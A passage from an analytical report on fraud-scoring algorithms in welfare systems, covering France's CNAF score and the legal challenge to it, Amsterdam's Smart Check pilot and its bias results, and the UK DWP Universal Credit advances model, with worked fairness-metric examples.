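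Low disposable income, youth, divorce, a recent change in the family, and receiving disability benefit or benefits for poor households all raised the score. So did having children, especially children over 18. A high income lowered it sharply. The reporters used 0.6 as an approximate threshold because 89% of the people flagged had scored at least that. An average family with a stable income scored 0.33, and an average person who worked and received disability benefit scored 0.66.

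Some inputs had odd effects. A household's score rose if it had last emailed CNAF three or four months earlier, but fell if the last email was more recent or a month older. For a household with a score of 0.52, this alone could determine whether it was flagged.

### What the code can and cannot prove

The code shows that receiving disability benefit raised a person's score. This is direct evidence of how the model treated a protected characteristic, and the Swedish reporters had no comparable evidence. It does not show how many disabled people CNAF flagged, because the score also depended on other traits, and traits tend to occur together. For example, having a child aged 12 to 18 raised the score, but people with children that age tend to be over 34, which lowered it.

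The code also cannot show whether the flagged groups made more mistakes. CNAF released only overall results for the more than 700,000 checks that its model had triggered since 2019. In 35% of them the household had to repay money, and in 17% CNAF owed the household money. Without a breakdown by group, nobody outside CNAF could calculate precision or false positive rates for disabled people or single parents.

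In January 2026 CNAF replaced its model and published the code and a *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The developers excluded sex, nationality, address, contacts with CNAF and earlier checks from the inputs, and statistical selection removed disability benefits.

The new model predicts whether a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. CNAF trained it on 12,000 randomly chosen cases, of which 18% had such an overpayment, and will keep it fixed for several years, so the results of its own checks cannot feed back into it. The model has two versions, one for months before the state began pre-filling income declarations and one for months after. CNAF combines their scores until March 2027, when only the second will remain.

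CNAF also published how often each type of household in the random sample had a large overpayment. The odds ratio in the table is the factor by which an answer multiplies a household's odds of a large overpayment, compared with the reference answer for that question, everything else being equal.

| Household | Odds ratio, earlier months | Share with a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| No in-work benefit (reference) | 1 | 11% |
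| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 42% |
| No income (reference) | 1 | 15% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 4% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 32% |
| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 33% |

These figures support CNAF's claim that its inputs predict overpayments. But some of the link with poverty comes from the choice of target. A household that receives €100 a month cannot build up an overpayment of €600 in six months unless it was entitled to nothing. CNAF acknowledges that larger benefits automatically make it easier to pass the threshold. The target also excludes underpayments. CNAF defends this on the grounds that only 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments.

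### Single parents and equal burden

CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group, contains enough information to test equal burden for single parents. They accounted for 27% of large overpayments, but for 43% of the top 5% of scores and 49% of the top 1% under the old model. Their share of the top 5% changes little under the new model, at 43% in the version for earlier months and 40% in the version for later ones.

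The score therefore fails equal burden, but this does not prove that it overestimates single parents' risk. According to the minutes, the rate of large overpayments was 31% for single parents and 18% overall, which implies about 16% for everyone else. If CNAF scored households only on whether they had a single parent, and could check just 5% of households, it would check only single parents, although 73% of large overpayments were in other households. A score that ranks people by risk can therefore fail equal burden even if it estimates every group's risk correctly. Women's extra burden in Sweden is harder to justify, because women there made no more mistakes than men.

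The working group pointed out that single parents' share would fall if CNAF checked more people, because it would reach further down the list. According to CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), members of the full ethics committee had noted a month earlier that no algorithm can meet every standard of fairness and that CNAF would have to choose among them.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

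In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to abandon the score. Ten more have since joined them. In a brief dated 30 January 2026, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, the original applicants argue that the score discriminates both directly and indirectly.

The claim of direct discrimination relies on the code. French law protects people against discrimination based on family situation and economic vulnerability, and several of the new model's inputs reflect one or the other. According to the brief, CNAF answers that it needs this information to calculate benefits. The applicants reply that using someone's family situation to work out what they are owed is different from using it to decide whether to investigate them. That distinction is persuasive, but CNAF can still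 argue that a legitimate aim justifies the use of economic criteria. It says in its note that such criteria are unavoidable when most benefits depend on income, and that households with no income would face more checks if it chose whom to check at random.

The claim of indirect discrimination relies on an internal CNAF study from October 2025, which compares the highest-scoring 5% of recipients with all recipients. The applicants say it shows that single mothers and households with a non-EU national are over-represented in the top group, even under the new model, which has no input for sex or nationality. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable evidence. The applicants answer that it covered every recipient in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result. However, the study measures only who gets high scores and does not compare error rates.

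The applicants also say that the score breaks EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The dispute is about how closely staff follow the list, and the working group's minutes contain evidence for both sides. Staff check nearly all of the top 1% of scores, but under the old model they still had not checked 37% of households scoring 0.9 or above after twelve months.

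The court had not ruled when the applicants filed this brief. The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in the spring. The coalition also wants the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply across the EU.

### What the EU AI Act requires

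The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. It has banned certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to Computer Weekly, these systems must meet strict technical, transparency and governance requirements, and authorities must assess the risks to people's rights and set up safeguards before using a system.

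Under the Act as adopted, these high-risk rules start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the date for new systems depends on whether that change became law. The original text gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring systems in use before the rules start into compliance, unless the authorities significantly change the design.

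It is less clear whether a score that only selects people for checks counts as assessing their eligibility. David Nolan of Amnesty International told Computer Weekly in 2024 that it was difficult to say where the Swedish model would fall under the Act, partly because the agency had disclosed little about it. CNAF may not regard its score as AI. It scores millions of households every month, but according to its ethics committee's minutes, the family benefits branch does not yet use AI on an industrial scale.

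## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Most of the welfare models described so far drew attention only after years of use, and critics could blame poor design or weak testing. Amsterdam tried to avoid both problems with its model, Smart Check. The city left out protected characteristics, tested the model for bias before it could affect anyone, compared it with human caseworkers and gave journalists the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public systems in use are still rare. Smart Check is therefore probably the best available test of whether technical fixes can make such a model fair.

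### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to investigators if anything looks suspicious. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home, and payments may be late in the meantime. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong.

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing software to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to open fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

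Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. In its simplest form, this kind of model learns a separate curve for each input, which shows how many points each possible value adds or subtracts. Training builds the curves in many small steps, each adjusting one curve to reduce the remaining errors. The model adds up the points and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, using the same formula as the French family benefit score. Anyone can see from a curve how much, for example, a third address adds to an applicant's score, which is very hard with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees.

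The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit applications and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnic origin. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as "investigation worthy". One enforcement employee then checked whether the flag made sense, a second carried out any investigation, and someone from another department decided on the benefit.

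### Training on past investigations

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that labeling cases "investigation worthy" was partly subjective. More than 50% of the training cases also had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

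A mismatch that large changes what a score means. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, compared with 7% of new applications. In the training data, a score of 0.56, the threshold for flagging, means odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.27 to 1. Among new applicants the starting odds are 7 to 93, so the odds at the threshold fall to 1.27 × 7/93, or roughly 0.1 to 1. An application that barely gets flagged has about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94. These figures are rough because they treat the caseworkers' 7% as the true rate and assume that the inputs are equally informative in both populations.

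### The first model's results

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

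| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (100% minus precision) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The base rates can be calculated from the last two rows. Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group whose applications were in order. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 divided by 25.86 gives 53%, so 47% were investigation-worthy. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 divided by 43.88 gives 40%, so about 60% were investigation-worthy.

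These base rates come from labelled data and are far too high to describe everyone who applies for welfare in Amsterdam. The difference between them may also reflect how caseworkers used to pick cases. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, more of the investigated Dutch applicants would have done nothing wrong, and the recorded base rate for Dutch people would be lower even if both groups made mistakes equally often.

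### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to judge the model by its false positive share. It reasoned that unnecessary investigations harm people, so each group should carry an equal part of that burden. It rejected comparing the share of flags that were wrong because it thought that measure mainly reflected how efficient the predictions were and took too little account of the effect on vulnerable groups.

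That is a sensible reason for counting false accusations, but it doesn't explain why the city divided them by all applicants in each group. On the city's measure, the false positive share, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. Equalising the false positive share would not have closed the second gap. With base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, a false positive share of 15% in both groups means false positive rates of 28% and 38% respectively.

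The choice of measure matters less when few people in either group have done anything wrong. If 6% of one group and 8% of the other had done something wrong, a false positive share of 5% in both groups would give false positive rates of 5.3% and 5.4%. So the city's measure was misleading on the labelled data but might have been adequate for ordinary applicants.

### How reweighting works

To reduce the bias, Amsterdam gave past cases different weights in training instead of the usual equal weights. It gave more weight to cases that had been worth investigating if they involved people with Western nationalities, and less if they involved people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite for cases that had not been worth investigating.

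One common way to set the weights is to divide the number of cases there would be if nationality made no difference by the number there are. In an invented example with 500 past cases in each group, half of all the cases are investigation-worthy, so each group should have 250 such cases.

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy cases | 200 | 300 |
| Weight of each | 250/200 = 1.25 | 250/300 = 0.83 |
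| Other cases | 300 | 200 |
| Weight of each | 250/300 = 0.83 | 250/200 = 1.25 |

Suppose that 60% of the non-Western applicants and 20% of the Western ones have several addresses on file, and that within each group this is unrelated to whether a case is investigation-worthy. In the unweighted data, 55% of people with several addresses are investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of everyone else. The model would therefore add points for having several addresses, even though it is only a proxy for nationality. With the weights, both figures become 50%, so the input no longer helps the model predict which cases are investigation-worthy. If having several addresses did predict this within each group, the weighted model would still add points for it.

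The model does not need an applicant's nationality as an input, because the city uses that information only to set the weights. But reweighting is based on the assumption that people in both groups are equally likely to warrant investigation. The city cannot tell from the numbers in the records whether the difference between the groups comes from prejudice or is real, so reweighting could remove either some of the prejudice or some real information.

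### What reweighting repaired and what it made worse

On the test data, the repair made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities and largely closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look.

However, the city had corrected only for nationality, and men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and the difference grew after reweighting. Changing the weights can change the curve for every input, including those linked to parenthood. The city did not notice the increase because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

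Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that even if the model treated migrants fairly on average, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Testing one trait at a time can't rule this out. Testing every combination doesn't help much either, because dividing a few thousand cases this way soon leaves only a handful of people in each group.

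### Must one gap widen when another narrows?

Reweighting also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and in saying that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. Many people draw the same lesson from the COMPAS debate, but the identity behind that debate rules out only exact equality on all the measures.

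Amsterdam faced a trade-off between equalizing false positive rates and making flags equally reliable across groups. Non-Dutch applicants had a higher false positive rate than Dutch applicants, but their flags were more reliable. A higher threshold for flagging them would have narrowed the first gap and very likely widened the second. In the Swedish parental benefit model, by contrast, women had both a higher false positive rate and less reliable flags than men, so a higher threshold for flagging women would normally have narrowed both gaps.

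A more accurate model can shrink every gap between the groups, even in a case like Amsterdam's. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants warrant investigation. A model correctly flags 60% of these cases in each group, or 282 Dutch and 360 non-Dutch applicants, and wrongly flags 138 Dutch and 152 non-Dutch applicants.

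| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 9.2 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 12.0 |

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments on five real datasets that, if a small difference between groups is acceptable, it is often possible to find many models with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. It also found that such models can be easier to find when fewer people are selected, which is encouraging for an agency that can investigate only a small share of applicants.

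### The 2023 pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the model, lists April to July.

The bias came back in the other direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

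Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to work on it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

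### Possible causes of the reversal

Lighthouse Reports found many more false positives relative to false negatives than in earlier tests, which suggests that the extra investigations came from a threshold that was too low. We would expect this from a model trained on data in which more than half the cases were investigation-worthy, and the city could have fixed it by raising the threshold. A higher threshold might also have changed the gaps between groups, as it did for COMPAS, but there is no obvious reason why it would have reversed them.

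A change in the population could have caused this. The weights corrected for a difference between nationalities in old investigation files. If that difference was smaller or absent among the people who applied in 2023, the same correction would have been too strong and made the model too lenient towards non-Dutch applicants relative to Dutch ones. This fits the direction of the nationality result but explains the result for women less well, since the city had not corrected for gender.

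Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men, a 22% difference. A model equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would still produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, nearly one time in ten. With fewer wrong flags, a 22% difference would be even more likely to arise by chance.

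The labels were also noisy. A flag counted as a false positive if staff judged that the application had not needed investigating. If staff were quicker to see problems in applications from men or foreigners, they would have recorded fewer false positives for those groups, making the model seem biased against women and Dutch people. But prejudiced labels can't fully explain the apparent bias, because staff had also checked the first model's flags, and those results showed the opposite bias.

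The published results are not detailed enough to separate these causes. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the reporters, so it ran their tests itself and gave them only totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differ slightly from those in the city's bias report. A low threshold probably accounts for most of the extra investigations, while the reversal could be due to a mixture of overcorrection and chance.

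### The objection to scoring applicants at all

The people Smart Check was meant to help wanted the city to stop long before the pilot. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and exclude age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

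De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to approve the model. That seems an unfair response to the argument about proportionality, which doesn't depend on emotion or on whether the model is biased. A better response is that caseworkers already screen every application for the same small number of problems. Members might well accept that point, since Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had always considered the existing system discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the rising cost of living and its own distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

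Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a general case against a large class of such systems. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and then making decisions about those people based on the predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and studied eight systems closely, including COMPAS and the Allegheny screening tool. Seven problems kept recurring:

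- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome in the data may differ from what the agency cares about.
- The training data may not match the people the system is used on.
- People's futures are hard to predict, with or without machine learning.
- Technical fixes can't remove the inequality behind differences between groups.
- Giving people a proper way to challenge decisions uses up much of the promised saving.
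- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

Wang and colleagues conclude that we should presume such systems illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

Smart Check falls partly outside Wang and colleagues' definition. It flagged applications that looked suspect now, rather than predicting what applicants would do later, and it was trained on past judgements by city staff. Wang and colleagues put copying human judgement in a separate category, which has every weakness of that judgement except inconsistency. But several of their objections still apply, including the one about mismatched data. Their example is an American pre-trial tool whose thresholds led to too many detentions in some places, because violent reoffending there was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data. Amsterdam's threshold had much the same problem.

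Their demand about the burden of proof also fits Amsterdam's experience fairly well. The city had to show that its model was fairer and more effective than its staff, tested this on a limited scale, and stopped when the model failed. One could see that as a failure of responsible design or as an example of it working. The second view is little comfort to members of the Participation Council, who had objected to the test itself.

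Others question whether fairness measures should guide design in this way. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that these measures can at best help diagnose a discriminatory system, and that developers should never treat them as targets. A system with no gaps between groups can still be unjust, for instance if people have no proper way to appeal. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, reached a compatible conclusion in *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), which she wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she told Cursor that there are "a billion ways" to equalise selection between men and women, and that many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. She still thinks algorithms could be used properly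 to detect fraud in some cases, but doubts that it would be worth the cost.

### The caseworkers' own bias

Unequal treatment continued after the pilot ended, because the city went back to a process it had found to be biased. It had tested its caseworkers' decisions for comparison and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. During the pilot, the reweighted model also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

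Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds the decision to stop difficult because many of de Zwart's objections about layered biases apply to caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody in Amsterdam had tried to correct systematically. The city's executive had made a similar argument a month before the project ended. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local court of audit, it said that human bias is at least as hard to detect as an algorithm's, and that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias.

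This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to Smart Check only because it was biased. It is weaker against the Participation Council, which objected to the suspicion behind both the model and the caseworkers' screening. It also supports using software only if the software is better, which the pilot failed to show. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city couldn't compare the two methods for bias on the same applications because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

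The comparison gave Amsterdam a reason to examine its staff's decisions as closely as it had examined the model. A 2024 draft of Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a letter to the city council, lists the existing safeguards. A second person checks every decision on an application, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not ask about religion or origin. None of these would reveal a pattern like the one the city found. Complaints are unlikely to reveal one either, since applicants cannot see how caseworkers treat other applicants. The department had recorded only four complaints since 2020 with the word "discrimination" in their description. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

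## The UK's fraud model for Universal Credit advances

Amsterdam scrapped its welfare model after disappointing test results. The British government has also published unfavourable test results for a fraud model, but it kept using it. Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. In the year to March 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

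### How the model works

DWP used to require applicants for an advance to attend an appointment in person. After it moved applications online, fraudsters made about 100,000 false claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, takes these figures from a 2020 report by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending. DWP responded with several new controls, including a machine-learning model introduced in 2021.

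The model is a classifier trained on the outcomes of past advance requests. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, explains that it uses details of the claim to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. If the model rates a request as high risk, a member of staff reviews the evidence and approves or refuses the advance. DWP doesn't tell staff the score or that the model sent them the request, and it mixes in some low-risk requests so that they can't assume every case is suspicious. A claimant who is refused can ask for another advance, and their Universal Credit claim continues separately.

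The public record contains little else about the design. Trendall counted 17 fields that DWP had left blank, including the amount of data the model uses and how DWP collects it. DWP says this information could help fraudsters.

### The February 2024 analysis

For a time, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept its fairness results secret. Its annual report said that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns but did not give the results, according to *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project. The charity then obtained an 11-page analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request.

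Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP's analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in who was flagged and in what happened after a flag. But DWP had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell, for instance, whether the model was more or less likely to wrongly flag disabled people than others. Nor does statistical significance show that the disparities were large, because with hundreds of thousands of requests even a trivial difference will be significant.

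DWP had expected some disparity for disabled people and for people aged 25 and over, because both are linked to higher Universal Credit payments. It concluded that nothing pointed to immediate unfairness, mainly because a human always makes the decision. It had not analysed race, sex, religion or sexual orientation, but said it had no immediate concerns about those either, since the same safeguards apply to everyone. That argument is weak because safeguards can work better for some groups than for others, and DWP had not checked whether these did.

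Parliament's Public Accounts Committee drew on Public Law Project's evidence when it concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

### The July 2025 results

The promised assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. It reports the share of each group's requests that the model flagged, and the share of those flagged requests that staff then refused. The second share is the model's precision if the staff were right.

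DWP reports both measures as ratios to the largest group. If the model flagged 4% of one group and 2% of the largest, the ratio would be 2. DWP calls a ratio notable if it falls outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25, which it takes from the four-fifths rule. (The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.80.)

| Group | Compared with | Share flagged | Share of flagged requests refused | DWP's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
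| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
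| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

People over 65, who had the extreme figure of 49.24, made up just 0.1% of the data because they can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more important. This group was nearly three times as likely to be flagged as people aged 35 to 44, and staff refused a much smaller share of its flagged requests.

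DWP bases its verdicts on a rule that the two ratios should move in the same direction. It reasons that if a group's requests include more fraud, the model should flag more of them and more of the flags should be right. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high ratio doesn't mean that real members of the group are more dishonest. It found minimal concern of discrimination, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

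The assessment gives neither false positive rates nor the percentages needed to calculate them. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its flags were no more reliable for non-UK nationals. If the staff's refusals were correct, the share of applicants wrongly flagged was therefore at least 2.27 times as high among non-UK nationals as among UK nationals.

### The logic of an outcome test

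An outcome test checks whether flags prove right equally often in each group. Researchers have used such tests on police searches and mortgage lending. Suppose police officers find drugs on 30% of the White drivers and 15% of the Black drivers they search. One explanation is that they search Black drivers on weaker grounds. Similarly, if flagged members of one group prove guilty less often, the threshold for flagging them may be lower.

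By this test, DWP should worry more about the result for couples than the result for non-UK nationals. Staff refuse flagged requests from couples only about a quarter as often as flagged requests from single people. DWP's rule nevertheless counts this as a good outcome, because the model also flags couples slightly less often. The rule is flawed because a group could pass even if every flag on it were wrong, as long as the model flagged it slightly less often than the comparison group. Sweden's benefits agency also designed its own test, and a doubtful result passed it.

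The opposite happens for non-UK nationals. Staff refuse about the same share of flagged requests from them as from UK nationals, so the outcome test gives no sign of a lower bar for flagging them. Under DWP's rule, the result counts as inconsistent because the model flags non-UK nationals more often without being right more often. But a model that applied one bar to everyone could easily produce this pattern if one group had more requests above the bar, so DWP's rule can't show whether the model holds non-UK nationals to a different standard. I don't think the disparity is harmless, though, since honest non-UK nationals still come under suspicion more often.

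### When the outcome test misleads

The test has the same infra-marginality problem that arose in the COMPAS dispute. It counts everyone above the threshold, not only the people close to it, so it can indicate discrimination where there is none or miss discrimination that exists.

Take two groups with 1,000 requests each, most of them with almost no risk of fraud. The exceptions are these:

| | Group A | Group B |
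|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk requests | 100 with a 50% chance of fraud | 100 with a 30% chance of fraud |
| Lower-risk requests | 100 with a 10% chance of fraud | 100 with a 10% chance of fraud |

If the department flags every request with at least a 20% chance of fraud, it flags 100 in each group. About 50 of the flags are correct in group A and 30 in group B, a ratio of 0.6, which is close to DWP's figure for people aged 55 to 65. The ratio is below 1 because group A's riskiest requests are riskier than group B's, not because the department applied a lower threshold to group B.

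Now suppose the department lowers the threshold to 10% for group A only. It flags 200 of that group's requests, of which 50 + 10 = 60 are fraudulent. The flags are now right 30% of the time in both groups, so the outcome test detects no problem. Yet the department flags people with a 10% risk in group A and pays people with the same risk in group B straight away.

DWP could largely avoid this problem because, unlike most researchers who study police searches, it has a score for every case. It could compare how often staff refuse requests from different groups that only just passed the threshold. If refusals were much rarer for couples among these requests too, differences in how risk is spread would be a poor explanation for the gap.

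### Refusals as a record of fraud

A better comparison of scores would still depend on staff making the right decisions. DWP counts a flag as correct if a member of staff refuses the advance, and it has no separate record of who was committing fraud.

Suppose staff examine 100 flagged requests from UK nationals, 20 of them fraudulent, and 100 from non-UK nationals, 10 of them fraudulent. Staff catch all the fraud, but also refuse 10 honest non-UK nationals because they find foreign documents harder to verify. The records then show 20 refusals in each group, a ratio of 1, although the true ratio of non-UK to UK fraud is 0.5. DWP's figure of 0.97 for non-UK nationals could reflect similar errors. Staff could also make the opposite mistake, for example by giving older applicants the benefit of the doubt and approving some of their fraudulent requests.

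Computer Weekly points out that the 2024 analysis did not mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. Hiding the score and mixing in low-risk requests are sensible precautions against it, but they don't address prejudices or difficulties that staff bring to the work. Retraining might not help either, because a new version of the model would learn from any wrongful refusals in the records.

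### Why DWP could test only age

The UK's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, disability and age. DWP could calculate age from the date of birth on every claim. For most of the others it relies on an optional questionnaire, and it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people gave an answer other than "prefer not to say". Too few of the people the model flagged gave such answers for DWP to analyse those characteristics.

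The worry about missing answers is reasonable. If 500 of 1,000 flagged people state their ethnicity and 50 of those are Black, the total number of Black people flagged could be anywhere from 50 to 550. People who skip the question may also differ from those who answer it, especially if fraudsters avoid giving optional details.

DWP used nationality, couple status and reported illness to learn more about the model, but warned readers not to treat them as substitutes for protected characteristics. A couple may not be married, and an illness may not amount to a disability. The warning is less convincing for nationality. DWP says it is not a protected characteristic, but the Equality Act's definition of race includes it.

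Trendall quotes Amnesty International's complaint to Parliament that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That may be too pessimistic, because a low response rate to one questionnaire doesn't rule out using other data. In the Dutch student-grant case, the national statistics office supplied the missing data on origin. To do something similar, DWP would need a suitable source and a lawful way to use it. DWP also had too little data to examine combinations of protected characteristics, such as older women or disabled migrants.

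### Is the model worth it?

The department defends the model by comparing it with two alternatives. Paying advances without checks would let fraudsters take the money, and demanding evidence from every applicant would delay payments to people who need them quickly. Under the model, staff check only the riskiest requests, so most honest applicants avoid a check.

DWP also says that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random control sample. Its description of the sample is confusing, because it says that low-risk and high-risk requests were combined "in equal proportions". If half the sample had been requests that the model flagged as high-risk, the model could hardly have done more than twice as well as the sample. Presumably DWP sampled the same fraction of low-risk requests as of high-risk ones, or weighted the results.

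A model three times as good as random selection at finding fraud can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. DWP estimates that fraud and error cost at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances, or 7.5%. If a similar share of requests were fraudulent, at most about 22% of the model's flags would be correct, and more than three-quarters would fall on legitimate requests. This bound is rough because the estimate measures money paid out rather than requests, but DWP has published nothing more exact.

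The department says that a flag does little harm to honest people. Requests that the model flagged and staff approved had a median delay of one day, while requests not flagged by any fraud control were typically paid the same day. A one-day delay is far less disruptive than what happened in the Dutch childcare scandal. But a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and this one leaves out honest people whose requests staff wrongly refused.

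The savings are also small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from DWP's most senior official, puts the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. DWP says the model contributed to a fall of more than half in advances fraud. But Schofield's estimates of that fraud, £20–85 million for 2021–22 and £0–60 million for 2024–25, overlap, and DWP has no programme of random checks to measure it directly. The new controls together may have deterred many more fraudsters, as Schofield argues, but nobody has shown how much of that effect came from the model.

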